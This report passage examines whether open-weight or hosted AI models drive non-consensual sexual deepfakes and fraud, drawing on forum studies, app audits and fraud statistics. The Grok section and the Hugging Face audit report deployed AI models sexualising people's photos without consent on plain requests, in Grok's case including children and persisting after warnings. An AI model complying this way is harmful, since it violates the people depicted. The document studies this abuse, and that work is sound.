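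| 4chan board, January to March 2026 (Cui and colleagues) | No rule about fame | 16,876 requests | 74.8% |
| 4chan board, January to March 2026 (Cui and colleagues) | No rule about fame | 24,105 images and videos | 55.8% |

The best hint of a real shift comes from ActiveFence, a company that sells content-moderation services. Kamachee and colleagues cite its estimate that threads about making AI-generated NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023, just after Stable Diffusion came out. Hawkins and colleagues cite the same company for an 87% rise in sexual deepfake images of all kinds over the same period. Together, the figures suggest that private people's share of these fakes rose, but they aren't directly comparable because one counts threads and the other counts images.

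The 55.8% is itself uncertain. Cui and colleagues checked their celebrity classifier against 100 images they had labelled by hand, and it classified 88 correctly. If it was wrong about 12% of the whole collection, and every mistake went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. Ordinary people are clearly a large part of the targets on this board, but it is less certain that they appear in most of the material. The classifier's instructions were to name a celebrity only when very confident, so it may have counted some minor influencers as non-celebrities.

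The number of items also differs from the number of people depicted. The roughly 10,700 celebrity items depict 2,700 individuals, about four items each. Cui and colleagues did not count the individuals in the other 13,400 items. Non-celebrities would be about 71% of all the people depicted if each appeared in two items on average, but only a third if each appeared in ten. Cui and colleagues believe that most appear just a few times, which would make 71% the closer estimate.

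Fakes of celebrities have also become more common. Another forum that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied has a section that allows only fakes of well-known adults. After late April 2025, that section received 737 more posts a week than they would have expected from activity in the forum's other sections. Users elsewhere were requesting fakes of their classmates at the same time, so the abuse seems to have spread to more people rather than shifted away from celebrities.

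### Which models the makers used

Hive's detector also ranks the models most likely to have produced a picture, and Cui and colleagues used the top-ranked model. They attributed about 42% of the wholly generated images to Stable Diffusion models and another 15% to Flux. They attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. HunyuanVideo, also open-weight, came second with 7.3%.

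These shares depend on the detector's accuracy, and Cui and colleagues do not report how often it identifies the right model. Fine-tuning changes a model's output, which could make the detector less accurate. They also left out the 2,363 photographs in which AI had replaced the clothes, because the detector often misclassifies these as real. This gap is important because such a fake needs only one picture of the victim.

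The link between open weights and private victims is stronger for video than for images. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, accounted for 36.4% of the attributed images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many shared SDXL variants that depict particular celebrities. By contrast, Wan accounted for 61.0% of the videos of celebrities and 70.7% of those of other people.

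Knowing which model made a fake does not reveal who ran the model, because a website that charges to undress people in photographs could be running an open-weight model on its own servers. Users of the board posted links to such sites and to general hosted tools such as xAI's Grok. The data include a fake made on one of these sites only if someone posted it on the board.

In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues identified ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face. They searched for the models' names on six Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai material. For each model, they compared its share of the sexual results with its share of the other results.

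| Model | Reddit posts: sexual / other | Model listings: sexual / other | Videos on Civitai: sexual / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |

Wan dominates the sexual videos on Civitai, but it dominates the other videos there almost as completely, so its share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its general popularity. On Reddit, Wan's share in the sexual forums is two and a half times its share in the general ones, which suggests a real preference. However, search counts are crude, because some search terms, such as "Wan" and "Cosmos", are also ordinary words or names, and old posts count as much as new ones.

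The bigger limitation is that Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual content in general, including videos of people who do not exist. Searching for NCII directly would have raised legal and ethical problems, so they assumed that a model popular for sexual content is also popular for NCII. The assumption seems to hold for Wan, which also leads on a 4chan board where most threads seek fakes of real people. It fails for Stable Video Diffusion, which had the most hits in the sexual Reddit forums but was used for at most 7.3% of the 4chan videos, the share of second-placed HunyuanVideo. Stable Video Diffusion dates from 2023, so its Reddit total may be mostly old posts.

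Both studies show that people who make sexual fakes use open-weight models heavily, but neither can show whether a hosted model would have accepted the same requests.

### Civitai's removals and the re-uploads

By the end of 2024, Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their explicit consent, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 model variants there for generating images of real people. This suggests that the company mostly waited for complaints. Civitai hosted far more of these variants and allowed them as long as the pictures advertising them were not sexual.

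In May 2025, facing new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. The technology news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow to the nonconsensual AI porn ecosystem", according to Kamachee and colleagues. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

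The rescue seems to have been far from complete, since five thousand models is about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. The rest may have survived elsewhere, but a casual visitor could no longer find them all in one popular place.

In early 2026, Cui and colleagues followed links from the 4chan board and from guides its users shared, and found 4,216 models still available. Publishers openly described 1,451 of them as sexual. Nearly all of these were on a single archive that keeps copies of models removed from other sites. Of the models on the archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

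Around 900 sexual models remained available after they were removed, and users of the board knew where to get them. The 63% figure is not the failure rate of removals, because it comes from an archive of deleted models, where a high share is to be expected. To measure how well removal works, researchers would have to start with a list of removed models and see how many they could still find.

Closing a forum can have a similar result. MrDeepFakes shut down in early May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated how three other forums would have developed without these events, using those forums' sections for other kinds of pornography as a baseline. In the following months, one of the three, a 4chan board, received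 about 3,300 more posts a week than estimated. They conclude that users moved elsewhere rather than stopping.

The cause of the increase is hard to isolate. Civitai's ban came in the same month as the closure, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April. On one of the other forums, the increase began in March, before both the vote and the closure. Not all the new activity came from MrDeepFakes, since each of the three forums was busier in about a year than MrDeepFakes had been in its seven years, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro.

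Civitai's ban also targeted the models that least affect private individuals. Cui and colleagues found 864 sexual LoRAs that each depicted a particular person, and 98.6% of these depicted female celebrities. Someone who wants a fake of a classmate needs only a general sexual model and her photograph. A ban on likenesses does not cover the other 587 sexual models, which were not tied to one person. Removing those would protect more people, but it would also affect users who make sexual images of fictional characters or consenting adults.

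## Tests of open and hosted image tools

Makers of sexual fakes may favour open-weight models because anyone can download and alter them, or because those models rarely refuse requests. If only refusals matter, a hosted model that never refuses should lead to as much harm as an open-weight one, and an open-weight model behind a good filter should lead to little.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

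In 2022 two companies released image generators of roughly similar ability in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April and kept the model's weights on its own servers. It had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, and it refused sexual requests, monitored use, and could close accounts. At first it admitted users from a waiting list and did not let them upload photographs with realistic faces. It dropped both limits in September, after improving its filters.

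Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The accompanying software included a filter that checked each finished picture and withheld explicit ones, but it ran on the user's computer, so anyone could switch it off with a small change to the code. The model was trained on pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists LAION-5B among the general-purpose collections in which researchers have found pornography, intimate images shared without consent or child abuse material.

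Users later fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, and then Flux, into the tens of thousands of variants that depict real women. Outsiders know of nothing comparable that followed DALL-E 2, though only OpenAI could see what its users requested. Stability AI filtered most explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released that November, but anyone who disliked the change could keep using version 1.

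This contrast fits the view that publishing weights leads to abuse but can't establish that view, because the two products differed in several ways. Stable Diffusion was downloadable, but it also had different training data, a weaker filter, no monitoring and no charge per picture. Any of these might have attracted people who wanted sexual fakes.

Those people also chose their tool. If Stability AI had kept its weights private, some of them would have tried to get round OpenAI's filter, and others would have used older software. Ding and colleagues note that DeepNude, an app that made fake nudes from photographs of women, had over 95,000 active users in 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion was released. Some of the abuse that followed Stable Diffusion would therefore have happened anyway.

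The hosted model had strict safeguards and the open-weight model had weak ones, so comparing them can't separate the effect of hosting from the effect of safeguards. That would also require examples of an open-weight model on a server where someone could filter it and a hosted model that refuses almost nothing.

### Open models on Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face offers Spaces, free demonstrations that let visitors use a model through a web page while it runs on the company's servers. There were 1.5 million Spaces by July 2026. Both Hugging Face and the person who builds a Space can check its inputs and outputs, much as OpenAI does. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the research group AI Forensics, investigated whether anyone was doing so.

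In June 2026 they collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each. They used a language model to look for moderation in the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output, typically with the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture.

Reading a Space's code would not show whether the model itself was trained to refuse, so Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested nine leading models behind the image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in plain words for an undressed version, without tricks to get past a refusal, and seven complied.

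To find out what people want from such tools, they then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 classified 73% of them, or about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, who was a woman in 95% of cases. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor.

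Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person. Like the forum measurements, this suggests that most targets are not famous. But Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many photographs showed real people, since some may have been AI-generated. Gemma may also have failed to recognise minor celebrities. The researchers checked some of its classifications by hand but did not report an error rate.

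The researchers regard 73% as a lower bound for Spaces of this kind because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. The figure could also be too high. People can remove the background from a holiday picture on a phone or with any chatbot, but those whom such tools have refused have to keep looking and may try an unfamiliar Space. Anyone who saw the error message and tried again with a reworded request would also count more than once. The Spaces recorded nothing that could identify a user, so the number of people behind the requests is unknown. The week's traffic is good evidence that people seek out such tools for this purpose, but it can't show how many such requests Hugging Face receives overall.

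The audit also shows that open weights and missing safeguards are separate problems. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, and it could technically run a filter on its own servers. A week after publishing *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics had built a prototype that automatically identifies Spaces able to produce non-consensual intimate imagery, according to the project page. The people who built the Spaces and Hugging Face, which runs them, therefore chose to leave them unfiltered.

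Even if Hugging Face filtered every Space, a determined user could still download a compliant model and run it elsewhere, but many users would probably not bother. Bouchaud and Semenzin observe that people who make these images typically use online services instead of running a model at home. A filter on the popular services could therefore stop a good deal of abuse even though the weights are public.

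### Nudification sites and face-swap apps

Other businesses sell the finished result to people who may never have heard of model weights. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 easily found websites that offer to undress the person in a photograph. Nineteen specialised in women. Nine also offered to put the person into a sexual scene. Ten mentioned that the user needs the consent of the person pictured, three of them only in their terms of service. The researchers uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to send anyone's picture to such a site, so their findings describe what the sites advertise, not how well they work.

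Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, did test their tools, which were more innocent-looking phone apps. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps, of which 155 worked and let the user supply both the face and the body. They tried each of the 155 with four pairs of AI-generated pictures, covering men and women with light and dark skin. Each pair had one picture of a clothed person and one of a nude person.

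Of the 155 apps, 109 put the clothed person's face on the nude body in all four tests. Another 16 did so in at least one test, and 30 refused every time. None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification. More than half of the 109 charged for face swaps, at an average price of about $5.50. The true number of unsafe apps is probably higher, because Daffalla and colleagues left out apps that only swap faces in video.

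Apps whose terms prohibited harmful uses were no more likely to block the swap than apps without such terms. The store's rules may matter more. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to block prohibited material, while Apple has no specific rule of this kind. On Google's store 59% of the apps still failed all four tests, compared with 80% on Apple's. Daffalla and colleagues offer the difference in rules only as a possible explanation, since the two stores' apps may differ in other ways.

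Little is known about the models behind these products. Five of the 20 websites sold access to their model to other businesses, which could rebrand it, so there may be far fewer models than sites. According to their privacy policies, 81 of the face-swap apps process faces on remote servers and 17 do so on the phone, while the rest do not specify. Most of these products are therefore hosted tools from the user's point of view. Their operators may well be running open-weight models, which would spare them the cost of training one and the risk of a supplier cutting them off, but neither audit establishes this.

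Face-swapping also differs technically from undressing because the user supplies the nude body and the model only has to move a face. Keeping explicit pictures out of the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2, would therefore not prevent it. Checking the uploaded pictures would, and the 30 apps that refused every time show that a small developer can add such a check. An operator with its own servers is also someone a regulator can try to hold responsible, unlike an anonymous person with a downloaded model. That may be difficult in practice, since only three of the 70 Android apps came from developers in the United States.

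### Grok in January 2026

The strongest evidence against blaming open weights comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Ding and colleagues class its image model, Aurora, as closed. On X, the social network that xAI owns, users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account posted the result publicly. Requests to undress people increased during December 2025, and on 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

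The widely quoted figure of 3 million sexualised images is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies and campaigns against online abuse. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 (65%) of the sampled images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's calculation, which scales this up to 3,002,712. The sample included 101 images of children, which the same method scales up to about 23,000.

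Because the sample is so large, sampling error could change the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise, with sampling error alone giving a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total much more. The group counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so a man who asked to see himself in swimming trunks would count. The number of non-consensual images must therefore be lower than 3 million, by an unknown amount.

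Two other investigations used different samples and definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) counted people in minimal clothing, and most of its sample dates from before Musk's post.

| Source | Images examined | Dates of the images | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
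| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |

Much of this was probably done without consent. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to someone else's post, and that public figures appeared in only 6% of the images it collected. Conger and colleagues found that the women whose pictures Grok had altered included influencers, musicians, actresses and apparently ordinary users of X.

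Grok posted 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, where most makers appear to use open-weight models, received about 590 sexual images and videos a day. These counts are not directly comparable, because the 4chan material is sexually explicit, while much of what Grok posted on X showed people in bikinis or underwear. Researchers could also count Grok's images because it published them, whereas nobody can count what people make with downloaded models and keep to themselves. But even if only one in a hundred of Grok's sexualised images was as harmful as a typical fake on the board, that would be about 2,700 a day, more than four times the number posted to the board.

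AI Forensics stresses that simple requests to Grok worked. Users did not need to download anything, fine-tune a model or find a clever wording. Apart from the question of open weights, Grok's link to a social network made matters worse because its picture appeared beneath the woman's own post, where her followers could see it. An open-weight model on a home computer cannot post pictures there by itself.

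In January, after X had announced restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with a series of requests. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that the chatbot still sexualised people's photographs, even when told that the people had not consented. According to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests in the same investigation. Llama's weights are public, so its refusal restricts only people who use the model as Meta supplies it.

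Those refusals sometimes fail too. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation that found people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit images of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Still, the gap between Grok and its hosted competitors was wide, which suggests that a company's willingness to refuse matters at least as much as its control of the weights. Keeping weights private is not enough to prevent misuse, as Grok shows, though this does not mean that open weights are harmless.

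### Correcting a service and recalling a model

Because Grok runs on xAI's servers, the company could change how it worked for all users at once. On 8 January X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users (AI Forensics gives the date as 9 January), and the number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the turn of the year to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. A week after limiting access, X announced that it would no longer let anyone use the account to put real people into revealing clothing.

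The restriction to paying users was a crude measure, and AI Forensics objects that X made money from the ability to undress people instead of removing it. But the restriction excluded many users, since accounts with X's paid verification had made only 22% of the images before the change. Some of the excluded users may have moved to open-weight models, in which case the restriction prevented less misuse than this figure would imply. Others had probably joined in only because it took a single reply, and had no interest in setting up their own software. Nobody has measured how many users are in each group, though this would show how much misuse a hosted service prevents by refusing requests when open models are available.

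The correction was also incomplete, because the limits applied only to Grok's public account. Its separate app and website kept producing more explicit material in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit fakes still on Grok's platform. The UK regulator Ofcom opened an inquiry into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that in mid-October the regulator was still gathering evidence and had reached no finding on illegal content. The owner of a hosted model can correct it within a day, but others may need much longer to force the owner to act.

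Daffalla and colleagues note that since releasing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI has changed its acceptable-use policy to prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The company can enforce that policy on its own service, but not on the copies of the model that people downloaded in 2022.

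## Fraud statistics: who loses the money

Fraud, unlike fake intimate imagery, usually leaves a record of how much the victim lost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* adds up complaints from the public to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the bureau's office for reports of online crime. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British financial industry's trade body, adds up the losses that banks and card companies confirmed. In both countries, most of the growth in losses during 2025 was in frauds that mainly hit individuals, as the claim about open weights predicts, although the details fit the claim less well.

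### American complaints that mention AI

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.88 billion, 26% more than in 2024. For the first time, it tagged complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

Investment fraud, in which victims put money into a false scheme, accounted for $632 million of the tagged losses. Only $30 million came from business email compromise, in which the offender breaks into or imitates the email account of a supplier or executive to have a payment sent to the wrong place.

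| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Share of all losses | AI-tagged losses | Share of AI-tagged losses | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | 41% | $632 million | 71% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | 15% | $30 million | 3% | 0.5% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | 10% | $19 million | 2% | 1.2% |
| Romance and confidence | $0.93 billion | 4% | $19 million | 2% | 2.7% |
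| Government impersonation | $0.80 billion | 4% | $7 million | 1% | 0.8% |

Business email compromise makes up 15% of all losses but only 3% of AI-tagged losses. This gap may reflect which victims notice and mention AI, rather than fraudsters using it mainly against individuals, because the tag means only that a complaint refers to AI. Someone who invested after watching a celebrity recommend a scheme may later learn that the video was fake, but an accounts clerk who paid a false invoice has only an email, which looks the same whether or not a chatbot wrote it. Investment complaints were 11 times as likely to mention AI as complaints about business email compromise. The same figures would result if fraudsters used AI equally often in both and investment victims were 11 times as likely to notice and mention it.

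The tag can also include cases where the offender used no AI. For example, a complaint about a fake "AI-powered" trading fund refers to AI even if the people behind the fund never used it. The FBI notes that investment fraud cost victims over $8 billion in total, and infers from the much smaller tagged figure that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the tagged figure would also be small if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

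The tagged figures are also incomplete. Each complaint has a single crime type, so the types should add up to the total, but they come to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million. If all of the missing $95 million belonged to business email compromise, its share of AI-tagged losses would rise from 3% to 14%, close to its share of all losses. That is unlikely, but the missing data make the 3% figure weak evidence.

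Business email compromise also affects individuals, such as home buyers who send their deposit to a fraudster posing as their lawyer. People aged 60 or over reported $568 million in losses from business email compromise, some for themselves and some on behalf of a business.

### Have American fraudsters left businesses alone?

The tag cannot show change over time because it began in 2025, but the FBI gives losses by type of fraud from 2023. Business email compromise cost $2.95 billion that year, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Investment fraud grew from $4.57 billion to $6.57 billion and then $8.65 billion. Business email compromise fell from about 24% of all losses to 15%, even though the amount lost to it did not fall. This is evidence against displacement, because fraudsters kept attacking businesses while taking much more from individuals.

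In one case, the same bank account received money from two fraud victims, an individual and a city government. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was completing a property deal got an email with false instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the city's bank recalled the payment. The account's owner was a money mule whom fraudsters had tricked into passing money on to Hong Kong.

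In 2025, investment fraud complaints rose faster than losses, by 52% against 32%, as extension would predict. But in 2024 losses rose faster, by 44% against 21%. Over the two years, the average loss rose only from about $115,500 to $118,500. Stealing that much would have been worth many hours of a fraudster's time even before AI reduced the work involved.

Much of the additional money also came from older people, who tend to have savings. Complainants aged 60 or over lost $7.7 billion in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, and that increase accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in all losses. They lost $38,500 each on average, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Giving an age is optional, so some of the increase may only mean that more people gave theirs. Still, fraudsters seem mostly to have taken more from people who were already attractive targets. AI could have helped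 them do this, but that would not be extension in the sense used here.

### Who bears each kind of loss in Britain

The American figures do not show who was left with the loss after any refund. The British figures come closer, because they separate two kinds of fraud with different rules. In unauthorised fraud, the account holder does not approve the payment, as when a thief uses stolen card details. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the fraudster deceives the account holder into sending the money.

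Unauthorised losses fell by 5% in 2025, to £703.4 million, while APP losses rose by 19%, to £576.4 million. Of the APP losses, £500.8 million came from personal accounts and £75.6 million from the accounts of businesses and other organisations. Both trends continued in the first half of 2026, when APP losses were 22% higher than a year earlier, at £316 million, and unauthorised losses were 2% lower, at £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

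Individuals bear very little of the loss from unauthorised fraud, because the law protects them and, according to UK Finance, banks refund almost every case. The bank then bears the loss unless it can pass it on, for example to the shop that accepted the card. The victim may still have been deceived, since fraudsters often talk people into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm a payment. Authorised and unauthorised fraud therefore differ mainly in who approved the payment and who has to pay for it, and much less in whether the fraudster attacked a computer system or a person.

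Victims of APP fraud make the payment themselves and are more likely to be left with the loss. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to individuals, very small businesses and charities for transfers between UK accounts. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* notes an exception for customers who were grossly negligent. The rules do not cover larger businesses or payments sent abroad.

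Victims of APP fraud got back £354.3 million in 2025, or 61% of what they lost, which left about £222 million unrecovered. Individuals bore £181 million of that and organisations £41 million. Individuals recovered 64% of their losses and organisations only 46%, so a business typically bears a larger share of its loss than an individual does. The £354.3 million includes money recovered from the accounts that received the payments, so banks did not pay all of it.

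A change in the type of fraud can therefore change who pays, even if the total stays the same. Suppose fraudsters take £100 less through stolen cards and £100 more by deceiving people into making transfers. Individuals would lose about £36 of the transferred money, whereas they would have lost almost nothing to the card fraud.

British fraudsters kept attempting unauthorised fraud in 2025, although the change in losses looks like displacement to APP fraud. Unauthorised losses fell by £41 million that year, while individuals' unrecovered APP losses rose by about £23 million. Adding the unauthorised fraud that banks say they prevented to the unauthorised fraud that succeeded gives a rough measure of attempts. By this measure, attempted unauthorised fraud rose from about £1.9 billion in 2022 to £2.4 billion in 2025, while the proportion that succeeded fell from 38% to 30%. Better defences would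 explain the lower success rate without any change of target.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Business Quarter reports 17% fewer cases of unauthorised fraud in the first half of the year, but organisations filed over 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database in the same months, a record for any first half. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the increase to identity fraud and the takeover of existing accounts, both of which involve getting past an institution's checks.

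### Impersonation scams fell while investment scams grew

UK Finance divides APP fraud into eight types, which fall into two groups. In the first four types in the table below, the victim means to pay a genuine person or organisation, but the fraudster tricks them into sending the money elsewhere. For example, in CEO fraud someone poses as a company's chief executive and orders an urgent payment. In the other four types, the victim pays the intended recipient, who turns out to be a fraudster.

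| APP losses, £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | 90.9 | 137.3 | 109.8 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Other impersonation | 55.8 | 77.5 | 67.8 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Invoice fraud | 68.8 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| CEO fraud | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Investment scams | 109.4 | 171.7 | 114.1 | 107.8 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
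| Purchase scams | 51.1 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 85.9 | 98.7 | 118.1 |
| Advance fee scams | 22.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.3 | 35.3 | 58.4 |
| Romance scams | 17.8 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| All APP fraud | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

Losses in the last four categories reached record highs in 2025. The foreword to UK Finance's report describes the first four as at record lows, which is slightly wrong for CEO fraud. The 197 cases of CEO fraud were the fewest on record, but losses were higher than in 2020.

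Losses to fraudsters posing as police or bank staff have fallen by 60% since 2021, even as the tools for imitation became cheap. This is hard to square with a simple account of AI's effect on fraud, because cloned voices and fluent, personalised messages should be most useful to a fraudster who has to pass for a particular person or organisation. The share of APP losses from scams that began with a phone call or text message also fell, from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. That comparison is shaky, because the share of losses with no known origin rose from 4% to 24% over the same period.

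Individuals gained most from the fall in impersonation scams, since £50.0 million of the £55.5 million lost to criminals posing as police or bank staff came from personal accounts. UK Finance credits the fall to public campaigns and the warnings that banks show customers before a payment. Banks also check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. This can expose someone posing as a solicitor or supplier, but it is much less useful against investment scams, because the victim intends to pay that account.

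AI may have made impersonation more common while defences improved even faster. UK Finance gives no figure for attempted APP fraud, so its data cannot show whether this happened. BioCatch, which helped produce the report and sells fraud detection to banks, measured a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025.

AI may also have contributed to the scams that grew. The FBI says investment fraudsters use it to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently, and to make videos of celebrities endorsing fake schemes. AI is less obviously needed for purchase scams, which made up 71% of British APP cases in 2025 and cost about £670 each, because a fraudster can advertise a nonexistent phone using only a photograph and a low price.

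### The trend before 2022

The first generative tools to reach a wide audience, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, appeared in the second half of 2022, so losses that were already growing before then must have had other causes, at least at first.

Generative AI may have helped to sustain the growth in American losses, but it did not start it. The FBI recorded losses of $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, increases of 64% and 49%. Losses have since grown more slowly in percentage terms, by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. In dollars, however, the last two increases were the largest, at more than $4 billion each.

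British APP losses remain below their 2021 peak of £583.2 million, the highest total since comparable figures began in 2020. Individuals lost £505.9 million in 2021, slightly more than in 2025, and accounted for 87% of the total in both years. After refunds and recoveries, their losses were about £272 million in 2021 and £181 million in 2025, a fall of a third before adjusting for inflation.

The trend depends heavily on the starting year. UK Finance links the 2021 peak to the pandemic, but individuals' gross losses rose by a third in the two years from 2023. The average loss per personal case also rose, from about £1,700 to £2,100, whereas extension would tend to reduce it. This rise may now be reversing, since APP cases grew slightly faster than losses in the first half of 2026. Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments that customers make through outside apps linked to their bank accounts,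 also found more frequent but smaller frauds at the start of the year. It reports that fraud rates for businesses remained well below those for consumers.

Card fraud fits the prediction of more victims and smaller losses much better. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, and the number of cases has doubled since 2016. But most of the fall in the average came before 2022, too early for AI to have caused it. UK Finance attributes the fall to one-time passcodes and other checks, which fraudsters can get round but which limit how much they take each time.

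Year-to-year changes also need some caution because banks revise their figures. UK Finance's *half year fraud report 2025* (2025) reported that authorised fraud fell and unauthorised fraud rose in 2024. In the revised figures published in 2026, authorised fraud also rose in 2024, by 5%.

### Other explanations for the rise

British fraud data do not record whether a fraudster used AI, and several other causes could explain the rise in losses. News coverage still often blames AI. City AM does so in its headline, and the consumer group Which? (2026) attributes the rise to "AI-driven scams".

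Stronger payment security is another possible explanation. If banks make it harder to break into accounts, criminals may turn to deceiving customers instead, a displacement that would not require AI. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch describes the change this way in UK Finance's announcement of the figures. However, the theory can explain only part of the trend. Losses from break-ins to online, phone and mobile banking fell by 24% between 2021 and 2023. APP losses should then have risen, but they fell by 21%. In 2025 losses from break-ins did fall while APP losses rose, but the £39 million fall was less than half of the £92 million rise.

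Cryptocurrency could well explain why individuals' losses in the United States grew so much faster than those of businesses, even if no fraudster had used AI. Unlike a bank transfer, a cryptocurrency payment can't simply be reversed. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money acted in 3,900 cases and secured $679 million of the $1.16 billion that fraudsters had tried to take. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 84% of the money lost to investment fraud, compared with 3% for business email compromise. But cryptocurrency does not explain the whole increase in 2025, when losses involving it rose by 22% and other losses by about 30%.

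Some of the rise may come from how people report fraud. Victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, and banks count the loss when they confirm it, so part of the 2025 total belongs to earlier years. The right to a refund, introduced in late 2024, may also have led more people to report small losses. Many victims never appear in the data. The £3.2 billion a year that Cornwell and Watkins estimated for individuals in England and Wales is well over twice the total that banks recorded for the whole UK.

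UK Finance puts much of the blame on social media and online marketplaces, where fraudsters advertise false investments and goods. It reports that 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online, but those cases accounted for only 32% of the money lost. The online share of cases had fallen from 78% in 2022, and Business Quarter reports that it fell further, to 58%, in the first half of 2026. Online advertising may well be the main route for purchase scams, but these figures do not show that it drove the increase in losses. They come from victims' accounts of where a scam began, which UK Finance does not check.

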